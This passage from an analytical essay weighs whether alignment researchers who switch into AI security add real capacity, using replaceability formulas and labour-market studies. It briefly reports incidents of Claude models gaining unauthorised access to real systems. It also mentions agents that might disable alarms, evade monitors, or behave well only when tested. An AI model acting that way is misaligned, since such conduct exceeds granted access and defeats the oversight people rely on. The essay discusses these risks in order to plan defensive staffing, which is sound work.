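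Other tasks are harder to hand over to a model because the right answer depends on the organisation and a mistake can do serious harm. If a model finds 4,000 flaws, somebody has to decide which ones an attacker could use, which can wait and which repairs might stop a hospital's systems from working. Somebody also has to decide whether to shut down a training run because of an ambiguous alarm, interview an employee who may be innocent, or tell a chief executive that a product launch isn't safe. A model can advise on these decisions, but a company will want a person to be accountable for them. When the suspected intruder is an AI agent, the company also has a good reason not to leave the decision to another copy of the same model.

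Better tools can also increase the amount of work, because they uncover more bugs to fix. Lea Kissner of LinkedIn told The Indian Express that companies would need people for the "bug-pocalypse", and that nobody would really understand how to do AI security sustainably for at least several years. Kissner was hiring security engineers at the time and could see the shortage first-hand, but predictions about AI several years ahead have often been wrong.

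Over the next year or two, experienced judgement will probably become more valuable and beginners' work less valuable. That is bad for most people who switch into security, because they would start as beginners. It also strengthens 80,000 Hours' argument that the field should hire people who already have experience.

Alignment researchers who test models have one advantage in this market, because they already have practice in directing agents and checking the agents' work. James Lyne, the chief executive of the SANS Institute, expects security staff who use AI to replace those who don't. Researchers could also use models to learn faster, by asking for an explanation of each unfamiliar log entry and then checking it. Those who skip the checking will seem to progress quickly until the model gets something wrong.

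Judgement may not stay scarce, since models keep improving and may eventually make many of these decisions well. 80,000 Hours warns that work in this field won't always stay useful for long. This uncertainty matters little for a three-month move into agent containment, but it is a serious risk for a researcher planning to spend five years becoming a hardware expert. That researcher would do better to look for a job where they can be useful in the first year, and decide about the remaining years later.

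### Signs that a switch is failing

Switchers and their employers should agree on what failure would look like before the move starts, since both will find reasons to continue once they have invested in it. Three months is too early to expect expertise, but some problems should already be visible:

- The switcher has finished courses but hasn't changed anything on a system that other people use.
- Their supervisor spends as long checking their work as it would take to do it, and the time isn't falling.
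- They can name 20 weaknesses in a system but can't choose two to fix this week.
- They keep putting off access reviews and software updates to work on a more interesting research question.
- They are living on a grant, and no employer has described a job that they could get at the end of it.

One of these alone might only mean that the supervisor is too busy or the project is badly chosen, so those are worth changing first. If most of these apply, the switcher should probably stop. Stopping at this point would cost the London nonprofit in the earlier budget roughly £60,000, compared with £230,000 for the full year.

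After 12 months, a switcher in a security team should be able to handle a routine alarm or withdraw someone's access without help. If colleagues still won't let them work on a live system unsupervised, another course is unlikely to change that. Someone training outside a company should worry if employers keep rejecting them for lack of experience and they plan to get another certificate. They could look for a temporary post, as the US academy's graduates eventually had to, or return to their old field and use their security training there.

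It can also be unclear whether retraining has worked. After a year, a researcher may be doing excellent work on monitoring AI agents and poor work on everything else the security team does. The employer could then drop the rest of the training and let them specialise. But if it moved them to defend its network, it still has to hire someone else to do that.

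## How to estimate whether a switch adds security capacity

Suppose a frontier company hires an alignment researcher for a cloud security job. If the runner-up would have done the job just as well, the researcher has displaced them, and the company is no safer than it would have been. The additionality of the move is the security work that gets done only because the researcher moved. Estimating it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the move, and the latter is always partly a guess.

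### A formula for one vacancy

The gain from one move, in years of an experienced hire's work, is:

gain = q(H − T) − f(1 − r)(H − v)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The period that matters, in years from the day the switcher starts |
| T | The time the switcher spends training before doing useful work |
| q | The switcher's productivity after training, where an experienced hire's is 1 |
| f | The chance that an experienced person would otherwise have filled the post |
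| v | How long the employer would have taken to find that person |
| r | How useful the displaced person is elsewhere in frontier AI security, from 0 (no use) to 1 (as useful as in this post) |

The estimate compares the work the switcher does with the work that frontier AI security loses because the other candidate didn't get the post. The field loses all of that candidate's work if they go to a bank, but none of it if they join another frontier company that had found nobody suitable.

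If the alternative to the switcher is somebody weaker than an experienced hire, f should be lower. For example, a 90% chance of finding someone half as good counts as 0.45.

The formula leaves out supervisors' time and the alignment work that the researcher gives up. Supervisors' time is easy to subtract because it is already measured in years of experienced work. The alignment work is harder to subtract because somebody has to judge how much a year of it is worth compared with a year of security work.

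### Two illustrative cases

Both cases cover three years and assume the employer would have needed six months to find somebody else, so H = 3 and v = 0.5. The other inputs are guesses chosen to illustrate the method.

| | Ordinary company security post | Post needing both security and AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0.25 |
| q | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| f | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| r | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Work the switcher does | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.9 × 2.75 = 2.475 |
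| Work lost through displacement | 0.9 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.8 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.375 |
| **Gain** | **−0.6** | **+2.1** |

In the ordinary post, the researcher works for two useful years, but frontier AI security still ends up about seven months worse off. The result turns positive only when f is below 0.6 (1.2 ÷ (0.8 × 2.5) = 0.6), that is, when the employer has more than a 40% chance of not finding an experienced person.

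The estimated gain from the second post, which might involve designing monitors for AI agents, depends much less on the guesses. If employers could fill it as easily as the ordinary post, with f at 0.9 and r at 0.2, the gain would still be about 0.7 years. If the post stayed hard to fill but the researcher learned as slowly as in the first case, the gain would be about 0.8 years.

In the first case, the loss grows over a longer period, because each extra year adds 0.6 years of the switcher's work and subtracts 0.72 years of the other person's. Over five years, it reaches about 0.8 years of work. But switchers do improve. If productivity rose to 0.9 in the third year and 1 after that, the result would be −0.3 over three years and +0.3 over five. A researcher who becomes as good as a veteran therefore adds capacity eventually, but too late for an employer worried about the next two years.

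If training takes a fifth of a supervisor's time, as in the earlier budget, the first result falls to −0.8 and the second stays at about +2.

The lost alignment work matters more. If the researcher's old employer never replaces them, the second move trades three years of alignment work for about two years of security work, which is worthwhile only if a year of security work is worth about a year and a half of alignment work. But displacement applies to the old job as well as the new one, because someone else may fill it. If the employer finds an equally good replacement within six months, and that person would otherwise have left the field, alignment loses only half a year.

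The total gain depends more on which posts people take than on how many people switch. Suppose a nonprofit moves ten researchers, and three take posts that need both skills while seven take ordinary ones. The total gain is 3 × 2.1 − 7 × 0.6 = 2.1 years, the same as from moving one researcher into a post that needs both skills.

Suppose the second post goes to an experienced security professional from a bank, who needs six months to learn about AI agents and then works at full productivity. The gain is 1 × 2.5 − 0.375, which also comes to 2.1 years, but this move takes a defender from the bank rather than a researcher from alignment.

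The professional would do worse if most of the job were designing experiments to test whether a model evades its monitor. With a year of training and a productivity of 0.7, the gain would be about one year, and the researcher would be the better choice.

### The debate about replaceability

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have argued about f for more than a decade. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of that movement, originally used the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon has not saved 100 extra lives if another doctor would otherwise have performed most of them.

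80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says some readers were wrong to conclude that taking a good job achieves almost nothing, and apologises for having sometimes presented replaceability too simply. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, which lowers f in the formula. The best candidate may be much better than the next, which raises q relative to the alternative. The person who misses out can do useful work elsewhere, which raises r.

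The same article argues that being replaceable doesn't excuse doing harm. An alignment researcher who thinks a company is reckless can't justify joining it just by saying that someone else would have taken the job.

Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, accepts the principle of comparing outcomes but finds the replaceability argument "highly suspect". He also proposed the idea of threshold hiring, in which an employer hires everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of places. A switcher hired by such an employer doesn't take anyone else's place.

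The value of r is harder to guess than it looks, because a displaced candidate may displace somebody else. Suppose 70% of runners-up for ordinary posts find another post in frontier AI security, and those employers also had a 90% chance of finding someone else. Most runners-up then push out a third person, who may push out a fourth. If p is the share of displaced people who find another such post, following the chain to its end (and ignoring delays) gives:

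r = p(1 − f) ÷ (1 − pf)

With p at 0.7 and f at 0.9, r is only about 0.2. For the second post, with p at 0.6 and f at 0.3, r is about 0.5. So when employers can fill posts easily, displaced people add little elsewhere, even if most stay in the field.

*counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more hopeful version of the chain, in which one of the displaced applicants takes a job that would have gone unfilled. It also notes that normal hiring takes too long in an emergency, so somebody who is available and already has a security clearance may be the only candidate. Few alignment researchers have a clearance, but the three who investigated the Hugging Face breach were in a similar position, because OpenAI needed them that month and could not have recruited substitutes in time.

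### What an employer's choice reveals

The first case assumes that an employer with a 90% chance of finding an experienced engineer hires a researcher who needs a year of training, which a sensible employer wouldn't normally do. If the employer ran an open search and still chose the researcher, it had probably found nobody better, which lowers f.

Suppose the runner-up would have given the employer 1.2 years of work over the three years, the same as the researcher. Then f is 0.48, and the gain is 1.2 − 0.48 × 0.8 × 2.5, which is about 0.2 years. Supervision uses up nearly all of that gain. So a switch into an ordinary post after a fair competition probably adds about zero capacity, and the estimated loss of 0.6 years is too pessimistic.

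The pessimistic figure is more realistic when there was no competition for the job. A funder might pay for a researcher's placement, or a nonprofit might retrain one of its staff without advertising the job. Employers can also choose badly, especially if they know little about security, and some will prefer someone they already trust or can pay less.

80,000 Hours suggests that candidates ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. They could also ask how many experienced people reached the last round and how long the post has been open. An employer trying to attract a candidate has a reason to say they are irreplaceable, so the length of the vacancy is more useful than that claim.

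### Evidence from other labour markets

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs come into being when one more person joins a field. In the textbook model, the newcomer very slightly lowers pay. Employers respond by creating some jobs, and some other workers respond by leaving for other fields. How strongly each side reacts to pay is its elasticity, and the model's answer, always between 0 and 1, is:

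extra jobs = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If employers and workers react equally, one newcomer adds half a job. 80,000 Hours expects a newcomer to add less than half a job in fields where workers can easily go elsewhere, such as banking, and more than half in fields where workers strongly prefer the work, such as charities. It expects almost no gain where a rule limits the number of posts, and a gain of nearly one job in highly specialised work.

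Without differences in skill, training time or delay, the formula for the gain per year simplifies to 1 − f(1 − r). This gives 0.28 for the ordinary post and 0.85 for the specialised one, and both fit the ranges that 80,000 Hours suggests. The agreement is only a check on plausibility, because economists have few estimates of elasticities for particular industries, and nobody seems to have made one for frontier AI security.

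The evidence on how quickly employers replace people is better. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms. In the first year after a death, the firms had on average 0.34 fewer workers than similar firms without such a death. In later years, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. For ordinary jobs, this supports a high f and a fairly short v.

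Replacing a worker who died still cost about two years of that worker's salary in Jäger and Heining's model, or about one year if colleagues' higher earnings partly reflected longer hours. The cost was higher where few local workers had the same occupation. An earlier version of the paper, *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2021), reports that firms in these markets also responded by hiring less from outside. That fits a lower f for posts needing both skills, though these firms had fewer than 30 employees and were replacing workers in established jobs.

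American visa lotteries are a closer test of what happens when an employer gains an unusual recruit. The H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign graduates for specialist jobs. In some years employers wanted more visas than the law allowed and the government held a lottery, so researchers could compare employers that won with those that lost.

*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) found that each extra visa reduced the number of other workers at the firm by about 1.5, which is more displacement than the formula allows. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) contrasts this with a study of the following year's lottery by Parag Mahajan and colleagues, which found no overall loss of jobs for workers born in the United States. But each lottery win added only 0.29 foreign-born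 graduates, which suggests that many employers would have found somebody similar anyway.

The two studies covered different employers. The firms in the first were larger than the typical H-1B employer, and most had already secured other visas that year. In the second, winners with fewer than ten employees took on more native-born and foreign-born workers. If frontier AI security works similarly, a switcher is more likely to displace someone at a large company than at a tiny organisation, and more likely to help the tiny organisation grow. This is only suggestive, because neither study looked at security engineers.

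The most discouraging example comes from mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of its mathematicians moved to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, found that the total output of American mathematicians fell and the newcomers' work filled the gap. It found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the combined output.

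According to the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, the economists David Card and Giovanni Peri object that mathematics is an obvious place to find displacement, because leading universities have a fairly fixed number of posts and leading journals a fairly fixed number of pages. Much the same is true of a security team with a fixed headcount, but not of an organisation whose funder will let it grow whenever it finds a good person.

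### Money, experts and government recruits

Companies can fund new security posts within a week, but they can't quickly increase the number of people with ten years' experience. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* describes the same problem in research. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay does little to increase the number of researchers, so a significant part of any extra government funding raises their wages. A frontier company that doubles its hardware security budget may similarly pay more for the same few experts.

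This seems to favour switchers, who add people rather than jobs. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2000) criticises American innovation policy for increasing companies' demand for scientists and engineers regardless of whether universities would train more of them. Funders of AI security could make the same mistake by paying only for jobs. But a newly trained researcher adds to the supply of beginners, who are already plentiful. The supply of experts grows only if employers keep those beginners long enough.

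The shortage of experts also affects how to count displacement. If the company would otherwise have recruited its expert from another frontier company, a switcher who takes the post leaves that expert where they were, still protecting a frontier model. Then r is close to 1, and the switch in the first case adds 1.2 years instead of losing 0.6. If the expert would have come from a bank, r is close to 0. So a switcher who can do the work adds most where frontier companies mainly poach from one another. Such poaching is most likely in hardware security, but few researchers can do that work.

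Constantin describes both OpenAI and Anthropic hiring from government. An estimate of the capacity these hires add should also count what the government loses. When an agent leaves the FBI for OpenAI, frontier AI security gains an investigator and the government loses one, so the country has no more people catching spies than before.

Whether the move is still worthwhile depends on what the agency loses. If it has a younger officer ready for promotion, it may lose little. If the recruit had already lost a government job, as many CISA staff did in 2025, the company takes nothing from the government by hiring them. If the recruit's old unit warned AI companies about foreign hackers, those companies bear part of the loss.

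### The case that switchers duplicate existing hiring

A frontier company has strong reasons of its own to prevent theft, since its models are worth billions and investors ask about espionage. It can pay security engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year and recruit from a profession of millions, whereas alignment has a few hundred researchers. On this view, an alignment researcher who joins its security team fills a role the company would have hired someone else for, and leaves work that hardly anybody else can do.

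Companies can also reassign existing employees, as Anthropic did with its product engineers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes that move as temporary. Anthropic has also reduced permanent access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and expanded its monitoring. It could do all of this without waiting for alignment researchers to retrain.

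Even agent containment may not stay neglected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a mistake in setting up a test environment. The UK AI Security Institute reported another such incident from its own testing. A company that has had to publish a post like Anthropic's has good reason to hire people to contain its agents, so an f of 0.3 could soon be too low.

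The argument is convincing for most ordinary security posts but weaker for work that protects against attacks a company doesn't expect this year. Chaver describes security work inside frontier companies as focused on urgent, short-term implementation, and thinks people outside need to test solutions the companies will want later. Temporarily reassigning engineers doesn't help much with that, since they go back to their products.

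A large budget doesn't guarantee that a company will find someone who understands both security and how models behave. It may hire an excellent security engineer who has never considered that an agent might recognise when it is being tested. The engineer can learn this, but until then some of the work the company needs won't get done, even though the post is filled.

### The case that switchers fill neglected work

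If Chaver is right that hardly anyone outside the safety community will secure systems against rogue AI, f is close to zero for those jobs. A researcher with the skills in the second case then adds about 2.5 years of work over three years. The researcher displaces no runner-up, and sometimes the job exists only because the researcher proposed it.

A switcher may also do the same job differently. Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that someone on a frontier project's security team could do a lot of good if they were better at the job, or understood the dangers of AI better, than whoever would otherwise have it. They added that this person could push the project to take accidents more seriously. An experienced engineer from a bank might keep out more hackers but not consider whether the company's own AI agents could disable the alarms.

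*replaceability with differing priorities* points out that if you take a post that someone equally suitable wanted, much of your effect comes from what that person does instead, and they may not share your priorities. A displaced engineer who cares about catastrophic risk may work on another neglected problem, but one who wanted an interesting job will probably find it in another industry. A researcher who competes mainly with the second kind of engineer should assume a low r.

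Chaver also values this work because security people have already developed many of the techniques, so newcomers can make concrete progress sooner than in more speculative alignment research. Chaver adds that the work matters most if nobody solves alignment before AI becomes dangerous, and that it depends less than interpretability does on how future models are built.

But a post nobody else wants may also be one nobody will pay for. If a grantmaker funds it, the researcher may displace another project rather than another candidate. The same grant could have paid a security engineer to work on containment, or a founder to set up an organisation that employed several. For grant-funded work, the useful comparison is with the funder's next-best proposal.

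Some work could also be neglected because it wouldn't succeed. Chaver lists the objections that a truly superintelligent AI would evade any defence, and that security may be too expensive or too easy to defeat by manipulating people. Better security might also make other dangers worse, for example by concentrating power in the company that has it or by tempting a rival to strike first. She considers these objections reasonable. Estimating displacement can't resolve them, because they concern whether the extra capacity is worth having.

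Displacement is hardest to judge for containment jobs at frontier companies, where demand is rising and the number of capable applicants is unknown. A researcher's best argument for switching into one is that they could be productive within three months, because that keeps the gain positive even if f turns out to be high.

### Moving researchers or recruiting security professionals

A funder who wants more security can also persuade experienced professionals to leave ordinary industry and teach them what is different about AI. If a professional needs a month to settle into the ordinary post, the formula gives 1 × 2.9 − 1.8, a gain of about 1.1 years, even though somebody else would probably have filled the job.

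| Who takes the post | Ordinary company security post | Post needing both skills | What else loses a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | −0.6 years | +2.1 years | Alignment research |
| Professional from ordinary industry | +1.1 years | +2.1 years | A bank or similar business |

The professional is therefore the better choice for an ordinary post and, on these inputs, an equally good one for a post that needs both skills. Losing a defender does some harm to the bank and its customers, but the bank can choose a replacement from a much larger pool than an alignment group can.

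That comparison assumes the professional will take the job. Open Philanthropy's failed search suggests that unusual posts at small organisations can be hard to fill. But an employer could search before it moves a researcher. Suppose a three-month search has a 30% chance of finding a suitable professional for the second post. The delay reduces security work by a little over 0.2 years whether or not the search succeeds. The search saves 0.9 years of alignment work on average, because if it succeeds the researcher can stay in alignment for all three years. Unless the danger is immediate, the search is worth trying.

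Briefing professionals in groups could be cheaper still. Chaver says Coefficient Giving is interested in funding AI risk training for security engineers and forums where they can work together. 80,000 Hours notes that the funder also invites proposals for security workshops. A useful briefing would cover how agents get hijacked, why a model might behave well only during tests, where the weights are, and which of these problems existing security tools don't address. It would spend little time on how to train a model.

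Suppose 20 engineers take a 30-hour course and three later move into frontier AI security. Two of the three had already applied for such jobs, so the course gets credit for one move. If that person takes an ordinary post, the course adds about 1.1 years of security capacity and takes 600 hours of the students' time, roughly a third of a working year. If all three would have moved anyway, it adds no capacity.

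Funders can easily misread the results of such programmes. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested a scheme that helped educated young people in France find work. They randomly varied the share of job seekers who received help across 235 local labour markets. After eight months, those who got help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, particularly where competition for jobs was strong. Overall, the scheme had very little net benefit.

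A training programme that compared its graduates with rejected applicants could therefore overstate its effect, because some graduates may have taken jobs that the rejected applicants would otherwise have got. The comparison would count both the graduate's job and the rejected applicant's lack of one as effects of the programme. The programme would learn more by asking employers whether they had filled posts that used to stay empty, or created posts they would not otherwise have created. AI security programmes are probably too small for a trial like the French one, but they can record employers' answers.

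Researchers and professionals may also make each other more productive. In Jäger and Heining's study, when a highly educated worker died, colleagues in other occupations tended to earn less afterwards. This suggests that the worker had made them more valuable to the firm, although the estimate is imprecise. A security engineer can build a sealed environment while an alignment researcher works out what an agent inside might try. A nonprofit with money for two containment posts might do better to hire one of each than two of either, and the engineer could train the researcher on the job.
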